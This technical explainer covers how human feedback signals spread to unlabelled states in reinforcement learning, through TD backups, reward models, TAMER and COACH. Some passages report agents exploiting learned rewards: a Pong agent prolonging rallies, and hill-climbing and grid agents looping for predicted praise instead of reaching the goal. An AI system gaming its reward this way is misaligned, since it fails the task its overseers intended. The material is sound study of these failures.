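# How value signals from human feedback spread to unlabelled states in reinforcement learning

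## What do reward, value and label mean here?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by acting, observing the results and receiving numerical rewards. A person often oversees the training and occasionally judges or corrects the agent. Suppose the agent is learning to drive, and the person in the driver's seat takes the wheel for a few seconds during an hour's drive. Those seconds show what the person thought the car should do. For the rest of the hour, the agent has only a record of where the car was, what it did and where it ended up, with no human judgement attached. The problem is to work out what the agent can learn from that record.

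Experiments usually require more human input than that. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained driving agents under live human supervision. The person supplied about 1,200 of the 20,000 steps in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and 14,600 of the 40,000 in MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic. The agent did most of the driving in both.

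### States, actions and rewards

A state is the situation the agent is in at one moment, and an action is what it does there. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) trained a program to weave a car between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The state was the car's distance from the median, its orientation and speed, its distances to the edges of its lane, and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead in each lane. The action was a steering angle and a speed. A policy is the rule that maps a state to an action. Some policies give a single action for each state, while others give a probability for every possible action.

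The theory usually assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. This assumption doesn't hold in real cars, and Kelly and colleagues point out that the human driver has much information that the program doesn't receive. A person may therefore take over for a reason the agent cannot detect.

Driving happens in steps, say ten a second. A transition records the state s, the action a and the next state s′ for one step. If the step produced a reward r, the transition usually includes it.

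A reward is a number for a single step. A designer might set it to +1 when the car arrives, −1 when it crashes and 0 the rest of the time. Nearly every step then earns nothing, so the agent needs a measure that reaches further ahead. This is the return, the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma, between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

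The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent looks. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule of thumb that a factor of 1 − 1/T corresponds to a horizon of roughly T steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a γ of 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds, and a crash five seconds away counts less than a tenth as much as a crash now. Raising γ to 0.99 extends the horizon to ten seconds. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts.

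### Values and the Bellman equation

A reward covers one step, while a value covers everything likely to follow. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. It therefore depends on the policy. For example, braking late behind a lorry has a tolerable Q-value if the policy drives carefully afterwards, but a poor one if the policy tends to accelerate.

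The value of a state, V(s), is the average of the Q-values over the actions that the policy would choose there. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. On an empty road, a slight turn of the wheel may have a high Q-value, but its advantage is near zero because it changes little. Two car lengths from an obstacle, the same turn could have a large advantage even though every available Q-value is low.

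The agent has to estimate its Q-values from experience. Most methods start from a relation that the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out. For the best possible policy it reads:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state s′. When the next state depends on chance, the right-hand side is an average over the possible next states. In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. The version for a fixed policy replaces the maximum with the average value of the policy's own next action.

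The true Q-values satisfy this equation. An agent's estimates at first do not, and the temporal-difference error, or TD error, measures the gap:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The first two terms form the target. A Bellman backup replaces the old estimate with the target. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves the old estimate only part of the way to the target, by adding ηδ, where the learning rate η is a small number.

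In an invented example, the car is approaching a bend, and the estimate for its current action is 0.5. The step earns no reward, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 0.8. With γ at 0.95, the target is 0.76, so the TD error is 0.26, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 0.526. The estimate rose because the next state's estimate was higher, even though no person judged this step.

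Bootstrapping means using one learned estimate as the target for another. The alternative is to wait until the drive ends and use the return the car actually collected, which is called the Monte Carlo return. Murphy notes that these returns vary a great deal because each one combines the effects of many chance events.

An agent with a handful of possible actions can compare their Q-values and choose the action with the highest. A steering angle can be any number in a range, which makes that comparison impractical, so many driving methods train two functions together. The critic estimates values. The actor is a policy, and training pushes it towards actions for which the critic's estimates are high. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) introduced TD3, an algorithm on which Peng and colleagues later built. The critic in TD3 is a Q-function.

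Both functions can learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which the training procedure draws random batches, so each stretch of driving is used many times. This requires an off-policy method, which can learn about one policy from transitions that another policy produced. Q-learning, which is TD learning with the maximum in its target, is off-policy because the target contains the value of the best next action, whatever the driver did next. The data can therefore come from older versions of the agent or from a person.

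### What each human signal attaches to

A label is a reward, a target value or a correction that a person attaches to a particular state and action. An unlabelled state is one that the agent visited but no person labelled. People who train agents mostly give scores, comparisons, demonstrations or interventions, and these differ greatly in which states they leave unlabelled.

A score applies to an action that the agent has just taken. In the work that Peng and colleagues review, the score is often only a flag for right or wrong. If a person flags a car's drift to the right as wrong, the agent learns that this action was bad in this state, but not whether it should have braked or steered left. The other actions in that state stay unlabelled, as does every state in which the person pressed nothing. People also react a moment late, when the car has already moved on several steps, so the flag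 may be applied to the wrong step. COACH, an earlier method for learning from human feedback, explicitly accounts for this delay.

In a comparison, the person watches two recorded drives and picks the better one. The signal applies to the pair of trajectories (runs of successive transitions), not to any single step, so a drive can win despite a poor lane change. To get numbers for training, developers commonly fit a reward function to many such rankings. InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI, learned from human preferences in this way. An advantage of comparisons is that people can rank behaviour they could never produce. In an example from Peng and colleagues, anyone can see which of two attempts by a six-legged robot moved better, even though nobody can specify the exact torque at each joint.

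A demonstration labels each state in a person's drive with the action they took. It contains no number for how good that action was and no information about how bad the alternatives would have been. It also covers only the states the person steered into. A competent driver rarely drifts onto the verge, so the recording seldom shows how to get back from there.

An intervention is a takeover during training, and it gives more information about a single moment than any of the other signals. In the set-up of Peng and colleagues, the person holds down a button and drives the car. At each step of the takeover, the system records the state, the person's action, the action the agent would have taken, and the next state. The record therefore gives one action to prefer and one to avoid in the same state. The car carries out only the human action, so the state that would have followed the agent's action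 is unknown.

Every state outside a takeover is unlabelled. Peng and colleagues treat the person's lack of intervention in these states as approval, reasoning that someone who disliked the driving would have taken over. This is plausible for most of a drive, but it assumes, as they acknowledge, that the person pays attention throughout. It is least plausible in the seconds just before a takeover, when the agent was already steering into trouble and the person had not yet reacted.

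Unlabelled driving is still informative. Suppose the car is one metre from the edge of its lane, the agent steers slightly to the right, and a tenth of a second later the gap is 90 centimetres. Nobody has labelled this good or bad, but the transition shows which state follows from this action, and the Bellman equation links the action's value to the value of that next state. If a label elsewhere gives the next state a low value, that is a reason to lower the value of the action that led to it. Peng and colleagues keep the agent's unsupervised driving partly because it contains information about how the environment responds to actions, which a person's few corrections cannot supply on their own.

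### Copying the driver without a value function

The obvious alternative is behaviour cloning, which copies the human driver directly. It uses supervised learning to fit a policy that predicts the driver's action from the state, treating that action as the correct answer. It needs no reward or critic. Murphy dates an early use of it in autonomous driving to 1989. Its well-known weakness is that small errors take the car into states the demonstrations didn't cover, where it makes more errors.

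Interactive versions address this by collecting human answers in the states that the learner reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It begins with behaviour cloning on the expert's trajectories. The resulting policy then acts, and the expert supplies the correct action for each state it visits. The system adds these state-action pairs to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats the cycle. Ross and colleagues tried it on the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human providing the steering.

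In DAgger's simplest form, the expert's answers have no effect on the car while it is moving. This is harmless when the expert is a computer program, but a person steers by feeling and seeing how the car responds. In DAgger's mixed form, a weighted coin toss at every step decides whether the car receives the expert's action or the learner's. Kelly and colleagues argue that this is little better for a human driver, who experiences the constant switching as a lag in the controls and may start to overcorrect.

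HG-DAgger, a human-gated version of DAgger, lets the person decide when to switch control. The learner drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then takes full and uninterrupted control, brings the car back to safety, and returns control to the learner. The system stores human actions only from these recoveries and adds them to an initial set of demonstrations. In the experiments, the initial set held 10,000 labelled states, and each of five training rounds added at most 2,000 more. In the tests on a real car, the driver took control by turning the steering wheel and gave it up by pressing a button. The obstacles in these tests were simulated.

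In simulated tests, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either DAgger or behaviour cloning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in its later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag had begun to make the human labels worse. They say their method suits only tasks where a person can spot danger and react quickly.

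HG-DAgger and the method of Peng and colleagues both record human interventions, but Peng and colleagues criticise HG-DAgger for not using the data that the agent collects. HG-DAgger trains by supervised learning, which needs a human action to predict, and there is none while the agent drives alone. A critic can still learn from that data, because a TD error requires only a transition, a reward (which may be zero) and the current value estimates.

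## How does a label reach states that never received one?

A person's judgement can reach an unlabelled state by similarity or by succession. With similarity, a neural network trained on one situation gives nearly the same number to others that resemble it, even if there is no record of the agent moving between them. With succession, the agent's record shows one state leading to another, so a Bellman backup can pass the later state's value to the earlier one. This works even when the two states look nothing alike. After a few recorded drives, for example, the low value of a locked gate can reach the slip road that leads to it. Most working systems use both similarity and succession.

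### A learned reward for every step

A neural network computes all its outputs from one shared set of weights. Correcting the output for one labelled state changes those weights, so the outputs for other states change too, usually most for states that the network represents in a similar way. Every neural critic spreads labels like this, whether or not its designers want it to. A reward model is designed to do so. It predicts the reward a person would give for a state and action, so it can supply rewards for steps that nobody judged.

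Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a reward model to train simulated robots and Atari players that never saw the task's own reward. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. The model assigned a reward to every step in each clip. Its predicted probability that the person would prefer clip 1 was

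P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. Equal sums give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusted the weights until the person's actual choices became likely. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because people slip even when one clip is plainly better.

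A single comparison doesn't show which step made a clip better, but many comparisons together can. If people keep preferring clips in which the robot stays upright while everything else varies, the reward model can fit their choices only by giving upright steps a higher reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the predicted rewards while new comparisons continue to update the reward model.

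People judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, although each human result came from a single run. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each, or at most about six hours of play. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

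One result suggests that generalising between similar states can partly replace passing value back from later states to earlier ones. In some runs, a program replaced the person and always picked the clip with more true reward. With 1,400 of these comparisons, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before high reward. The agent would then rely less on backups to learn that such behaviour leads to high reward.

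### Relabelling what the agent did earlier

A reward model that keeps changing is awkward to combine with a replay buffer. Each stored transition carries the reward that the model predicted when the agent recorded it, so after a few updates the buffer mixes rewards from several versions of the model. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's recent experience, but these algorithms need a lot of new experience.

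Four years later, *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the replay buffer and corrected the rewards stored in it. The agent first explored without human input, earning a bonus for states far from those already in its buffer, which gave the teacher varied behaviour to compare. After each round of comparisons, the system retrained the reward model and used it to relabel every transition in the buffer. The actor and critic then trained on the relabelled data until the next round. A judgement about two one-second clips could therefore change the reward for any stored transition, including those collected long before the teacher made that judgement.

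In Lee and colleagues' tests on a simulated four-legged walker with 1,400 comparisons, relabelling alone improved the walking substantially, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. On three walking and running tasks, the full method with 1,400 comparisons performed as well as the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Their reimplementation of the 2017 method performed worse than its own underlying algorithm trained on the true reward. A program made all the comparisons, so they lacked the errors and inconsistencies of human judgement.

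In separate demonstrations, Lee and colleagues judged the clips themselves. They used 50 comparisons to teach a cart to swing a pole and 200 to teach the four-legged robot to wave a front leg. The 50 comparisons, each between two one-second clips, covered at most 100 seconds of behaviour.

### Where similarity misleads

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people judged, and an agent keeps moving away from that behaviour as it trains. Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part. In Enduro, a racing game, people gave about 1,300 comparisons throughout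 training to teach the agent to stay level with other cars. It mostly succeeded, but had trouble when the background scenery changed.

Two states can also look alike and have very different prospects. Greydanus and Olah (2019), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, illustrate this with Cliff World, a grid on which an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff. They add a long wall and estimate values by averaging over squares that are close in a straight line. Squares on opposite sides of the wall then influence each other's values, although the agent would have to walk around the wall to reach one from the other.

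A neural network can learn from experience which states have similar values, but early in training it may make the same mistake as the averaging method. The mistake does more damage with bootstrapping. Greydanus and Olah point out that when the network confuses two states, a Monte Carlo estimate is wrong at those states, while TD learning also uses the wrong value as a target for the states before them, which spreads the error.

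### Passing value back along a corridor

A corridor of five states, A to E, is a simple example of succession. The agent walks from A to E. Leaving E earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step earns 0. The reward of 1 could be a person's only label, given for finishing. With γ at 0.9, the Bellman equation gives E a value of 1 and, working backwards, gives the four unlabelled states values of 0.9 for D, 0.81 for C, 0.729 for B and 0.656 for A.

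How quickly an agent reaches these values depends on the order of its updates. Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with its target. If a one-step TD method updates the states in the order the agent visited them, it starts with A. A's target is 0.9 times B's estimate, which is 0, so A doesn't change, and neither do B, C or D. Only E, the state next to the reward, rises to 1. D rises to 0.9 on the second pass, C rises to 0.81 on the third, and A gets its value on the fifth. Of the 25 updates in those five passes, 20 change nothing.

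In backward order, the same method needs one pass. The first update sets E to 1, the next uses that value to update D, and the fifth brings A to 0.656. A replay buffer that supplies single transitions at random does no better than forward order on average, because it takes an average of five draws to get the transition from E, five more to get the one from D, and so on, or 25 in all.

In practice, learning rates are much smaller than 1, because rewards and next states vary and an estimate has to average over them. At a rate of 0.1, one backward pass would raise E to 0.1, D to 0.009 and A to less than 0.00001. Some value still reaches A in a single pass, but so little that the agent has to replay the corridor many times.

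Value can't spread to other states until the agent has reached the reward at least once. Before then, every target and estimate is 0. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, call this a basic inefficiency of TD methods when rewards are sparse. They propose that the agent also learn which states tend to follow others, since this requires no reward.

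### Moving value further per update

An n-step return is a target that includes the next n recorded rewards before it bootstraps:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

When n is 3, the first forward pass through the corridor sets C, D and E correctly, because the reward is within three steps of each. The second pass sets A and B. If n is large enough to reach the end of every episode, the target is the Monte Carlo return, and a single pass in any order sets all five values correctly.

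The longer target depends on what the agent did over all n steps, so if an early version of the agent blundered on the second step, the blunder lowers the target for the starting state. A one-step target contains only one recorded action, the one it evaluates, and the critic estimates the rest. When a replay buffer is full of old driving, longer targets therefore need a correction for the difference between the old policy and the new one.

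TD(λ) averages the n-step returns of all possible lengths, with weights that shrink by a factor λ (between 0 and 1) for each extra step. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD, and setting it to 1 gives the Monte Carlo return. In practice, the agent doesn't have to wait until the episode ends to compute this average. It keeps a trace for every state it has visited, multiplies all the traces by γλ at each step, and changes each state's estimate by the current TD error times its trace. With λ at 0.8, the traces in the corridor shrink by a factor of 0.72 per step. When the agent leaves E for the first time, the TD error is 1, and the estimates jump to 1, 0.72, 0.518, 0.373 and 0.269 going backwards. After one walk, all five estimates have moved in the right direction, though four are still too low. Greydanus and Olah note that averaging in this way often works better than either extreme.

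Prioritised sweeping uses the same one-step target but changes the order of the updates. It keeps a queue of state-action pairs, with those whose estimates would change most at the front. After updating a pair, it finds the recorded pairs that led to that state, calculates how much their estimates would now change, and adds them to the queue. In the corridor, it starts at E and works straight back to A. It needs an index of predecessors, which is simple to build for a grid but hard for camera images because they never repeat exactly.

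| Method, with a learning rate of 1 | Updates until all five values are right |
|---|---|
| One-step TD, forward order | 25 (five passes) |
| One-step TD, random order | 25 on average |
| Three-step returns, forward order | 10 (two passes) |
| One-step TD, backward order | 5 (one pass) |
| Prioritised sweeping | 5 |
| Monte Carlo returns | 5 (one pass) |

The case for TD depends on different trajectories passing through the same states. The corridor has only one trajectory, and in these figures Monte Carlo returns are as fast as any other method, so there is no reason to bootstrap there.

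### When a failed drive and a successful drive cross

Suppose the agent has recorded two drives. The failed drive passes through states F1 and F2 to a junction X, where the agent turns right and crashes for a reward of −1. The successful drive passes through S1 and S2 to the same junction, where the agent turns left and reaches its destination for a reward of +1. Every other step earns 0, and γ is again 0.9.

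A Monte Carlo estimate gives each state the average return of the drives that visited it. Only the failed drive visited F1 and F2, so their estimates are −0.81 and −0.9. Both drives visited X, so its estimate is the average of −1 and +1, which is 0. That average does not affect the estimates for F1 and F2.

TD learning calculates the value of F2 from the value of X, which both drives contributed to. If the backup averages over a policy that turns left half the time, X and every state before it are worth 0. If the backup uses the best action at X, X is worth 1, and F2 and F1 are worth 0.9 and 0.81, the same as the corresponding states on the successful drive.

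| State | Monte Carlo return | TD, average next action | TD, best next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (failed drive) | −0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| F2 (failed drive) | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| X (both drives) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S2 (successful drive) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| S1 (successful drive) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

The early part of the failed drive has received credit for a success it never led to. Greydanus and Olah describe this as averaging over paths instead of trajectories. Two ways into X and two ways out make four possible paths, and TD uses all four even though the agent has driven only two. The credit is deserved if the state contains everything relevant, because a car from F2 can then turn left just as well as a car from S2. With many more drives through F1, some of them turning left, the Monte Carlo estimate for an even-handed policy would also approach 0, but TD gets there with two drives. How much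 less data TD needs in general is a question for the theory of when TD beats Monte Carlo.

The merging is wrong if the state leaves out something that affects the outcome. If the failed car reached the junction with worn brakes, and the agent has no reading of its brakes, the two arrivals at X were different situations recorded as the same state. TD would then credit F1 with a left turn that this car could not have completed.

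Real trajectories hardly ever pass through exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in an empty room, which almost never does. Drives recorded as a dozen continuous measurements are more like the fly's path. Value can therefore spread from one drive to another only if the critic treats nearby states as nearly the same.

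Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested how much of this sharing comes from TD itself. Their agents picked up boxes on a grid and carried them to targets. Agents that used rewards received 1 when all the boxes were in place. In one test, the agents trained on moves between adjacent quarters of the grid, then had to make a diagonal move, which they could do by combining two familiar ones. With one box, a TD agent succeeded on the diagonal almost every time, while two Monte Carlo methods did far worse there than on the training moves. With four boxes, the TD agent's success rate on the diagonal fell to zero.

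In another test, the agent learned to move two boxes while a third was already in place, and then had to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods also did well here, though they have no explicit mechanism for joining pieces of experience. Bortkiewicz and colleagues think the network joined them implicitly, by representing related states in related ways. Using a much larger critic helped both kinds of method, and made more difference than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo. The experiments used a small grid with six actions, so the results may not hold for cars or robots. But they give reason to doubt that backups explain every case in which a label seems to have spread.

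### The best next action or the policy's average

The junction also shows why the choice of backup matters for human feedback. Under the best-action backup, the −1 for crashing does not reach any state before X. A person's disapproval of an action reaches earlier states only if all the alternatives also have low estimates, whereas approval reaches them as long as the approved action has the highest estimate. Under the average-action backup, both reach earlier states in proportion to how often the policy takes the action.

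The right backup depends on how the agent will act in future. The crash should count against F1 only if the agent will keep making mistakes at X. Cliff walking, a standard exercise, shows the difference. Each step gives a reward of -1, a fall gives -100 and sends the agent back to the start, and the agent makes a random move one time in ten. An agent trained with the best-action backup learns to walk along the edge, because the best next action never steps off, but its random moves occasionally send it over. An agent whose backups use the actions it really takes, including random ones, learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during training. If the random moves gradually stop, both agents end up on the route along the edge.

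Actor-critic methods for continuous actions fall between the two. Their backup uses the critic's estimate for the actions the actor would currently choose. The algorithm inside PEBBLE does this and adds a small bonus for keeping the actor's choices varied. Its targets at first reflect the value of the current actor's choices, then move closer to the value of the best action as the actor improves.

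### What the data has to contain

Backups move value only backwards along recorded transitions. If a person labels the junction X, backups can update the values of F2 and F1, but not those of the roads beyond X. They also can't reach a stretch of driving that never leads to a labelled state, directly or through another drive, so its values have to come from similarity. This holds whether the label is a reward or, as in the method of Peng and colleagues, a value that the person's action sets directly.

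The discount must also leave a large enough gap between the values of two actions for the agent to choose between them. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth less than 0.01 at a distance of 44 steps, and the gap between actions is smaller still. At that distance, an action that wastes one step lowers the value by about 0.001 when γ is 0.9, and by about 0.006 when γ is 0.99. An error of 0.01 in the critic's estimates can hide either gap. Raising γ very close to 1 doesn't help, because the wasted step then barely lowers the value. Errors also accumulate over long chains of backups. AIhub's *RL without TD learning* (2025) concluded that nobody had yet found an off-policy method that scales well to complex tasks with long horizons.

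Finally, the backups should use actions that the data covers. The maximum in the target includes actions that neither the agent nor a person has tried in the next state. The critic can estimate the value of an untried action only from similar cases, and taking the maximum favours the most inflated estimate. Greydanus and Olah give the example of a gambler who plays a hundred slot machines, hits the jackpot on one, and concludes that the casino is worth a jackpot. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and taking its value from another, as if the gambler asked what a friend won on the same machine.

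A second set of estimates helps less when neither set has any data. In Bortkiewicz and colleagues' diagonal test, the agent sometimes dropped a box in the goal quarter too early. This left the boxes in an arrangement it had never seen in training, so it had no recorded transitions from which to learn what to do next.

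## Should a human's signal be treated as a reward, a value or an advantage?

Suppose a person watches the agent walk the corridor from A to E and presses a key worth +1 after every step towards the exit. Each press gives the agent a number for a state and an action. That number could be a reward, a value or an advantage, and each requires a different calculation.

If a human's +1 is treated as a reward, the agent must add the discounted value of the next state before it can compare actions, so it needs backups to estimate that value.

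If the +1 is a judgement of long-run quality, the person has already looked ahead to the exit. The number is then an estimate of the Q-value, and the agent can choose the action with the highest number. Backing it up as if it were a reward would count the future more than once. If a person rates every step of a long, good route at 0.8, an agent that sums these ratings with a discount factor γ of 0.9 gets estimates close to 8.

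If a human's +1 for a step forward is an advantage, it measures how much better that step is than what the agent usually does in that state. The step earns praise while the agent still wanders, but no longer does once the agent always walks forward. The agent should make praised actions more likely, and has no reason to add later scores to earlier ones.

Suppose the person in the corridor gives 0 for a step back. The agent then leaves if the signal is treated as a value or an advantage, but not if it is treated as a reward with γ at 0.9. Under the reward reading, leaving from E is worth 1 and ends the episode, while stepping back to D and forward again forever is worth 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7. An agent that maximises its return therefore turns back at the exit, as it would for any γ above about 0.62. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of 1 for each step back would remove the loop, but a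 penalty of 0.5 would not.

### Acting on predicted scores

TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, needs no look-ahead. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2015) describes the system as first dividing each score among the steps the agent took shortly before, to allow for the trainer's slow reactions. TAMER then trains a reward model on these scores, and the agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted score.

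TAMER is the same as reinforcement learning with γ = 0, where the reward and the Q-value are equal. The agent therefore works whether the person meant to reward a single step or to judge the future, as long as the best action gets the highest score. The person's labels affect other states only through the model's generalisation to similar states.

Without backups, the problem becomes ordinary supervised learning, which is much easier. However, Knox and Stone point out that the model can contain a policy but not the goal behind it, so the trainer has to micromanage the agent. A score for reaching the exit doesn't help the agent choose actions at the far end of the corridor, however often it has walked through there.

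Other researchers had also discounted human rewards heavily. Programmed reward functions are rarely used with a discount factor γ below 0.9, but most earlier systems trained by people used values between 0.7 and 0.9. One used 0.99 with five-millisecond steps, so a reward one second away counted only 13% as much as an immediate one.

### Loops of praise

Knox and Stone traced this pattern to human trainers' habit of giving more praise than punishment. They added up the scores that 46 people had given to TAMER agents playing Tetris or driving a simulated car up a hill. In 45 cases the positive scores outweighed the negative ones, and in the other case they were equal. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment.

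Mostly positive scores cause trouble in an episodic task, meaning one that ends when the agent reaches the goal, because reaching it also ends the praise, as in the corridor. To test this, Knox and Stone gave an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm the reward models learned from the 19 people who had trained the hill-climbing car. With γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ at 0.99, 18 did. Yet all 19 agents collected more predicted human reward per episode with γ at 1 than with γ at 0. The algorithm succeeded in maximising the scores, but this was the wrong objective for the task.

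Those trainers had taught an agent that didn't look ahead, and they might have scored a far-sighted one differently. So Knox and Stone ran a live experiment on a grid of 30 squares, using an algorithm called VI-TAMER. It learns the same model of human scores as TAMER, but treats the predictions as rewards and updates the value of every square about 40 times per step. Each trainer worked with one of five discount factors (γ), and the agents reached the goal less often as γ rose. For 35 of the 42 trainers, the reward model contained at least one loop with a positive total reward.

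When γ was 0.99 or 1, most trainers adapted by giving more punishment than praise, but half of all the mainly negative trainers still created a loop. Purely negative scores would remove every loop and work as long as the goal was the only way to end the episode. If a pit closer than the goal also ended the episode, an agent that received only punishment would do best by going straight into the pit.

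Making the task continuing worked better. In this version, reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start and the rewards keep coming. If a trainer adds the same extra reward c at every step, every value rises by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of actions stays the same. But in an episodic task, a longer route collects more of the extra reward. With this change, agents did about equally well at every γ below 1.

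The far-sighted agents also did better than the short-sighted ones when they started off the usual path or found it blocked. Knox and Stone started the successfully trained agents from each of ten squares off the usual path. With γ at 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual path, nine of the 19 found another way, and no agent with a γ below 0.9 did. Some of these agents may have visited the off-path squares more often during training, which weakens the comparison of off-path starts. Still, the results are good evidence that an agent can learn what to do in states where nobody has guided it by backing up human scores from other states.

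VI-TAMER could update all 30 squares at every step, which is impossible in a task like driving. When Knox and Stone concentrated the updates on squares near the agent, as most reinforcement learning methods do, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that praise was again the cause. All estimates start at 0, so squares where the agent has been praised look better than squares it has never seen, and the agent stays near the praised ones. They recommended short-sighted learning for practical applications at the time and left far-sighted learning from human scores in large tasks as an open problem.

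### Praise as a message

People might create loops of positive reward only because they find the arithmetic of rewards hard. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested whether people instead use praise to tell the learner which actions are correct. They compared a learner that adds up future praise with one that takes praise to mean "right" and punishment to mean "wrong". If the first learner doesn't look ahead, both learn the same behaviour. If it does, they behave differently when a loop has a positive total, because only the learner that adds up praise would exploit it.

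In one experiment, 39 people were asked to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and keep out of a garden. Each person judged 24 separate moves on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). One possible circuit of six moves went along the path and back through the garden. The scores for these moves had a positive total for 36 of the 39 people, and the average total across all 39 was 1.2. Most people believed that a dog would accept some punishment in exchange for more reward, since 92% said that it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

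In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog whose behaviour improved over several days. At the end, the dog walked the circuit, and the scores from 24 of the 37 people still added up to a positive total. Scores for correct steps had shrunk but remained positive.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) extended these experiments. In one, 41 people trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven consecutive days. By then the average total for the circuit was no longer clearly different from zero, though correct steps still earned praise. Another experiment found no difference between a scale that offered only physical treatment, such as shocks and biscuits, and one that offered only words. People who receive punishment also seem to treat it as a message. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative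 Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expected harmless punishments with a clear message to work as well as harmful ones.

Some trainers, however, judge where an action leads rather than the action itself. When Ho and colleagues grouped the original 39 trainers by strategy, 15 praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones, but 16 judged the square the dog reached. These 16 praised any step onto the path, including steps away from the house. TAMER would not add up this praise, but its model would still learn that walking in the wrong direction was good.

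### Feedback that depends on the learner

The shrinking praise could mean that the trainers were getting tired, or that they were comparing the dog with its own past behaviour. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, designed an experiment to distinguish these explanations. People trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, some saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, others an adequate dog that took a long detour, and others a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the long detour.

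The first step of that detour was therefore the same action in the same state for everyone. On a scale from −50 to 50, the median score was +24 among people who had seen the bad dog, −23.5 among those who had seen the adequate dog, and −18 among those who had seen the good dog. Fatigue can't explain the change of sign, and neither can a fixed reward function, which gives one number for each state and action.

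An advantage has the right properties. A mediocre action has a positive advantage when the agent usually does something worse, and a negative one when it usually does something better. As an agent adopts the best action, that action's advantage falls to zero, because the average it is compared with rises to meet it. MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), on this idea. After each score f, it changes the policy's weights θ by

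Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of the action taken, the gradient ∇ is the direction that raises this probability fastest, and α is a learning rate. In an ordinary actor-critic method, the critic's TD error often takes the place of f, because its average equals the advantage. COACH uses the person's score instead, and so has no critic and no Bellman backup.

If the human's signal is an advantage, the agent doesn't need to add later scores to earlier ones, because doing so adds noise without changing the average. The advantages of the policy's own actions average zero in every state, so whatever the agent does now, the advantages it can expect later also average zero if it keeps to its policy. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses this fact to prove that a variant of COACH converges under advantage feedback.

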